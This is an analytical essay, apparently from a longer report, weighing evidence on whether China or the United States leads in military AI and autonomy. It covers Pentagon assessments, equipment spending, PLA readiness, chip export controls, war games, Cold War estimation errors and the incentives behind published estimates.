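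The Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), the Pentagon's latest annual report on the PLA, describes the AI features shown at the 2024 Zhuhai air show as either "aspirational future-oriented claims" or modest abilities for narrow tasks. The uncrewed systems China advertised generally still needed people to set fixed targets beforehand, steer them remotely or give them extensive instructions. This reliance on people contradicts the idea that China already had a fully autonomous force.

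The Tribune's *Chinese military threat grows, according to Pentagon report* (2026) notes that the Pentagon's annual report, published on 23 December 2025, covers events only up to early that year. The report therefore can't show whether the aircraft at the September parade were any better. The officials who thought the United States was behind may have had newer intelligence, or they may have been reacting to the parade.

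American development had advanced by the time their view became public. The weapons maker Anduril first flew its Fury drone, which resembles the Chinese aircraft, on 31 October 2025. It began production in Ohio in March 2026, three months ahead of schedule. This suggests that any American lag in this class was months or a few years, though a drone leaving the factory is still some way from being useful in a squadron.

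Spending is the closest thing to a common measure of fielded equipment. CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* (2026) describes an estimate by the Long Term Strategy Group, a Washington consultancy, that China spent $158 billion on equipment in 2024, about $6 billion more than the Pentagon. China has been ahead since 2022, when the difference was about $3 billion, according to ChinaTechNews' *China outspent US on military equipment for third straight year* (2026). The Pentagon's total budget is still much larger, but more of it goes to running its existing forces.

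A $6 billion lead is too small to trust. China does not publish what it spends on equipment, and the Pentagon's annual report estimates only that China's total military spending in 2024 was between $304 billion and $377 billion, a range twelve times as wide as the supposed lead. It is safer to conclude that the two countries now buy roughly similar amounts of equipment, which is a large change from 20 years ago. The $6 billion figure also covers all equipment, from frigates to boots, so it does not show which country has bought more autonomous systems.

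### Whether the PLA could use what it has

Training and doctrine probably matter more than any other item in the table, and analysts disagree about them most. *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (Tirk, 2026) describes a wide range of opinion among specialists. Those at one end think the PLA cannot overcome its cultural and organisational problems, or that its main job is to protect Communist Party rule. *The Chinese Military's Doubtful Combat Readiness* (Heath, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, takes that view and calls China's ability to turn equipment into combat power "far from proven".

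In the CSIS report *Peace Disease*, Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) give more specific reasons for doubt. They interviewed military operators from the United States, Australia, India, Japan, the Philippines and Taiwan who had dealt with the PLA at sea, in the air or on land. They found that China had improved in almost every area but that several weaknesses could hurt it badly in a war. Each PLA unit has both a commander and a political officer, who might disagree or slow each other down. Party leaders have also removed many senior commanders. Corruption may have left the PLA with defective weapons and false training records.

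Jones and colleagues expect the PLA to struggle with "dynamic targeting", which means quickly finding and attacking targets that nobody planned for. Decision-support software could help, and the PLA's tenders show that it wants this software. But software trained on false maintenance and exercise records would reproduce their errors. Sophie Wushuang Yi, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told C4ISRNET that the PLA's centralised habits are also an obstacle. She added that Chinese academics openly accept in their papers that China can't yet close its overall gap with the United States in military AI.

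The interviews are good evidence of how Chinese crews behave in peacetime encounters, but weaker evidence of how they would behave in a war. Jones and colleagues also looked specifically for weaknesses, because they thought other studies focused too much on strengths. They acknowledge that any military, including the American one, would face serious problems in a war against a major power.

The American military also has personnel problems. Dotterrer describes an Army programme in which promising officers study AI but are then promoted less often than their peers, because the four-year course makes them miss the jobs that promotion boards look for. An army that buys good software but drives out the officers who understand it may get little from its lead. Nobody has a reliable way to weigh this problem against Chinese commanders' dependence on political officers.

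### What chip controls change

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The Pentagon's annual report judged that in 2024 limited access to these chips still held back China's AI industry. It also listed five ways in which China was responding:

- getting more out of weaker chips;
- stockpiling, including about 50,000 Nvidia chips held by DeepSeek and its parent company;
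- buying through shell companies, which got Huawei about two million chip components from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC;
- investing in Chinese factories;
- acquiring foreign experts and designs, legally or otherwise.

American policy also changed direction in December 2025, when the White House allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. At that time, 18 of the world's 20 largest AI clusters relied mainly on chips of the same generation, according to Dotterrer, so the decision gave up much of the advantage the controls were supposed to protect.

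A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 tightened the controls again. Chinese companies had been able to use advanced chips without importing them, by renting time in data centres abroad. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains that the chips now need a licence if the data centre supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese AI company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. The rule is too new for anyone to have measured its effect.

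Even if chip export controls greatly weaken Chinese AI models, they might have little effect on Chinese weapons. The guidance computer on a Ukrainian attack drone can cost less than $100 and needs no advanced chip. The controls should matter more for software that plans campaigns or searches huge collections of images, which needs far more computing power. But the military probably needs only a small share of a country's chips, and a government can give it priority.

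The PLA may also be preparing to do without American chips. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation studied several hundred PLA tenders from 2025 and found more contractors promising to use only Chinese hardware, such as Huawei's. Reuters could not independently confirm this (BusinessWorld, 2025). If Cheung is right, export controls may slow the PLA now but leave it less vulnerable to them later, so they would help the United States more in a war that came soon than in a competition lasting decades.

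### Losing every war game

In December 2025 the New York Times editorial board described the Overmatch brief, a classified study by the Office of Net Assessment. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that the brief lists weak points in American supply chains and Chinese abilities to destroy American forces. The editorial also quoted Hegseth, who said in November 2024, before he took office, that "we lose every time" in the Pentagon's war games against China. Hot Air's *Is the US Military Overmatched?* (2025) quotes more of the remark, in which he claimed this had been so for 10 to 15 years and partly blamed slow weapons buying.

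War games are closer to net assessment than chip counts are, because two sides play against each other in a specified place. But outsiders can't check the rules of a classified game, and planners often choose a hard scenario to find weaknesses. A loss in such a scenario gives them a reason to fix something, but it doesn't measure the chance of losing a war.

Almost all of the games also examine the same hypothetical conflict, as a critique published in Lawfare pointed out. It is normally a Chinese attack on Taiwan, close to Chinese bases and far from most American ones. Games that share an assumption about how many missiles get through do not provide independent evidence for their result.

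Public war games have had different results. The New York Sun's *Is the Times' Chinese Triumphalism Fit To Print?* set Hegseth's claim against a 2022 simulation in which CSIS played out an invasion of Taiwan 24 times. In most runs, the United States, Taiwan and Japan stopped the invasion, but they usually lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. CSIS and Hegseth agree that the war would be terrible for American forces but differ on whether Taiwan would fall, which depends on assumptions about Japan, warning time and missile stocks.

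Those stocks have since shrunk. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Out of Ammo* (August 2026) claims that the depleted American arsenal can no longer deter an attack on Taiwan. The munitions shortage is a strong reason for concern, but whether it has destroyed deterrence depends on what Chinese leaders believe, and counting munitions cannot establish that.

None of these games tests AI very well. A designer has to decide in advance how much better a swarm or a planning tool makes a force, and there is little evidence for that estimate. If the designer assumes that autonomous drones hit their targets twice as often, the side with more of them will do better, but that result only reflects the assumption.

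### Three famous estimates and what analysts later found

Declassified records make it possible to check how well American analysts judged the Soviet Union.

| Subject | American estimate | Later finding |
|---|---|---|
| First Soviet atomic bomb | Most likely in mid-1953 | August 1949 |
| Soviet heavy bombers | As many as 800 by about 1960 | Fewer than 200 |
| Soviet intercontinental missiles | Possibly 500 by 1961 or 1962 | About four ready to launch in 1961 |

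The fear of a "bomber gap" grew after an air show near Moscow in July 1955, where the Soviet air force reportedly flew the same new bombers past the crowd more than once. American analysts estimated how many bombers Soviet factories could build and assumed they would build that many. From 1956, photographs from American U-2 spy planes showed far fewer bombers at Soviet airfields than expected.

The "missile gap" followed a similar course. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, analysts estimated how many missiles it could have if it tried hard. In June 1961 American intelligence agencies still thought it had 50 to 100 launchers. By September, after studying new satellite photographs, they had cut the estimate to between 10 and 25. Even that was too high, because Soviet leaders had decided to wait for a better missile.

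Both mistakes came from assuming that a rival would build as much as it could. The same objection applies to Driscoll's estimate that China could make more than eight million drones a year, and to conclusions drawn from a parade. Ira Stoll, criticizing the Times in The New York Sun, compares the missile gap to today's alarm over China's roughly 600 hypersonic missiles and points out that the United States has 11 aircraft carriers to China's three.

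Analysts can also underestimate a rival, as the Central Intelligence Agency did with the Soviet atomic bomb. On 20 September 1949 the agency repeated its view that the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb in mid-1953. Soviet scientists had exploded one three weeks earlier. The agency's analysts had expected a uranium shortage to slow the programme, but Soviet engineers found ore in central Asia and eastern Europe. The analysts had also underestimated how much Soviet spies had learned. Forecasts that a chip shortage will hold China back for a decade could be wrong for similar reasons.

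After the supposed missile gap was disproved, American analysts also overcorrected. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter showed in 1974 that most of the Pentagon's 1960s forecasts of Soviet missile numbers were too low. The Pentagon made a similar error with China. In 2020 it put China's nuclear stockpile in the low 200s and expected it to at least double over ten years, but by 2022 its estimate was already above 400. It now reports that production has slowed, though it still expects 1,000 warheads by 2030, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

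These cases show that analysts can greatly overestimate or underestimate a rival, even when the objects in question are as big as bombers. They can't show which error is more common, because estimates that were roughly right get little attention and famous mistakes are therefore not a fair sample. The mistakes in the Soviet cases ended when someone took a photograph or detected radioactive dust. Software doesn't show up in satellite pictures, so a mistake about autonomy could last much longer.

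The two errors also have different consequences. If the United States overestimates China, it wastes money, may field weapons before they work, and gives China a reason to build more. If it underestimates China, it may lose a war that better preparation would have prevented. A cautious planner will therefore prepare for a somewhat stronger China than the evidence suggests. That is a sensible precaution, but the planner should not report this stronger China as the best estimate.

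### Who gains from an estimate

Almost everyone who publishes these comparisons has something to gain from them. In 1961 US Air Force intelligence put the number of Soviet missile launchers above the agreed estimate, and the Air Force wanted more missiles. The Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, put the number well below. The Navy had just as much to gain, but its estimate turned out to be much closer to the truth, so a motive alone isn't proof that an estimate is wrong.

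Companies have different interests. Anduril benefits when officials believe American drones are behind, and Nvidia benefits when they believe chip controls do not work. Legislators can use a frightening estimate to win money for a factory in their district, or to win an election, as John F. Kennedy did with the missile gap in 1960. A researcher may get more attention for a warning than for a dull finding, but a paper about Chinese weakness also stands out once most experts are alarmed.

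China's government also has a reason to influence the comparison. It benefits from looking strong at a parade if that deters the United States, and from looking cautious at the United Nations. Yi works at a university in Beijing, where describing the PLA as restrained carries little risk. Her claim that the PLA is behind is more credible because it does not obviously suit the government.

Evidence deserves extra weight when it goes against the interest of the person giving it. Emelia Probasco, who studies Chinese military purchases and might be expected to stress the danger, told The New York Times that claims about the American Maven system may be overstated and that she suspected China already had something like it. Her remarks make the American lead look smaller and a Chinese equivalent less remarkable.

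The Pentagon's annual report is harder to judge. It played down the AI that China had displayed, only weeks before Hegseth called for "wartime speed", which would make it evidence against the Pentagon's own interest. But the administration was also seeking better relations with Beijing, and a milder account of Chinese power could have suited that policy. The Philadelphia Inquirer noted that the language had changed from earlier editions, and the preface describes relations as stronger than they had been in many years. The report's description of drones that need people to set their targets is more trustworthy than the tone of the preface, because it is specific enough that evidence from the next air show or a captured drone could disprove it.
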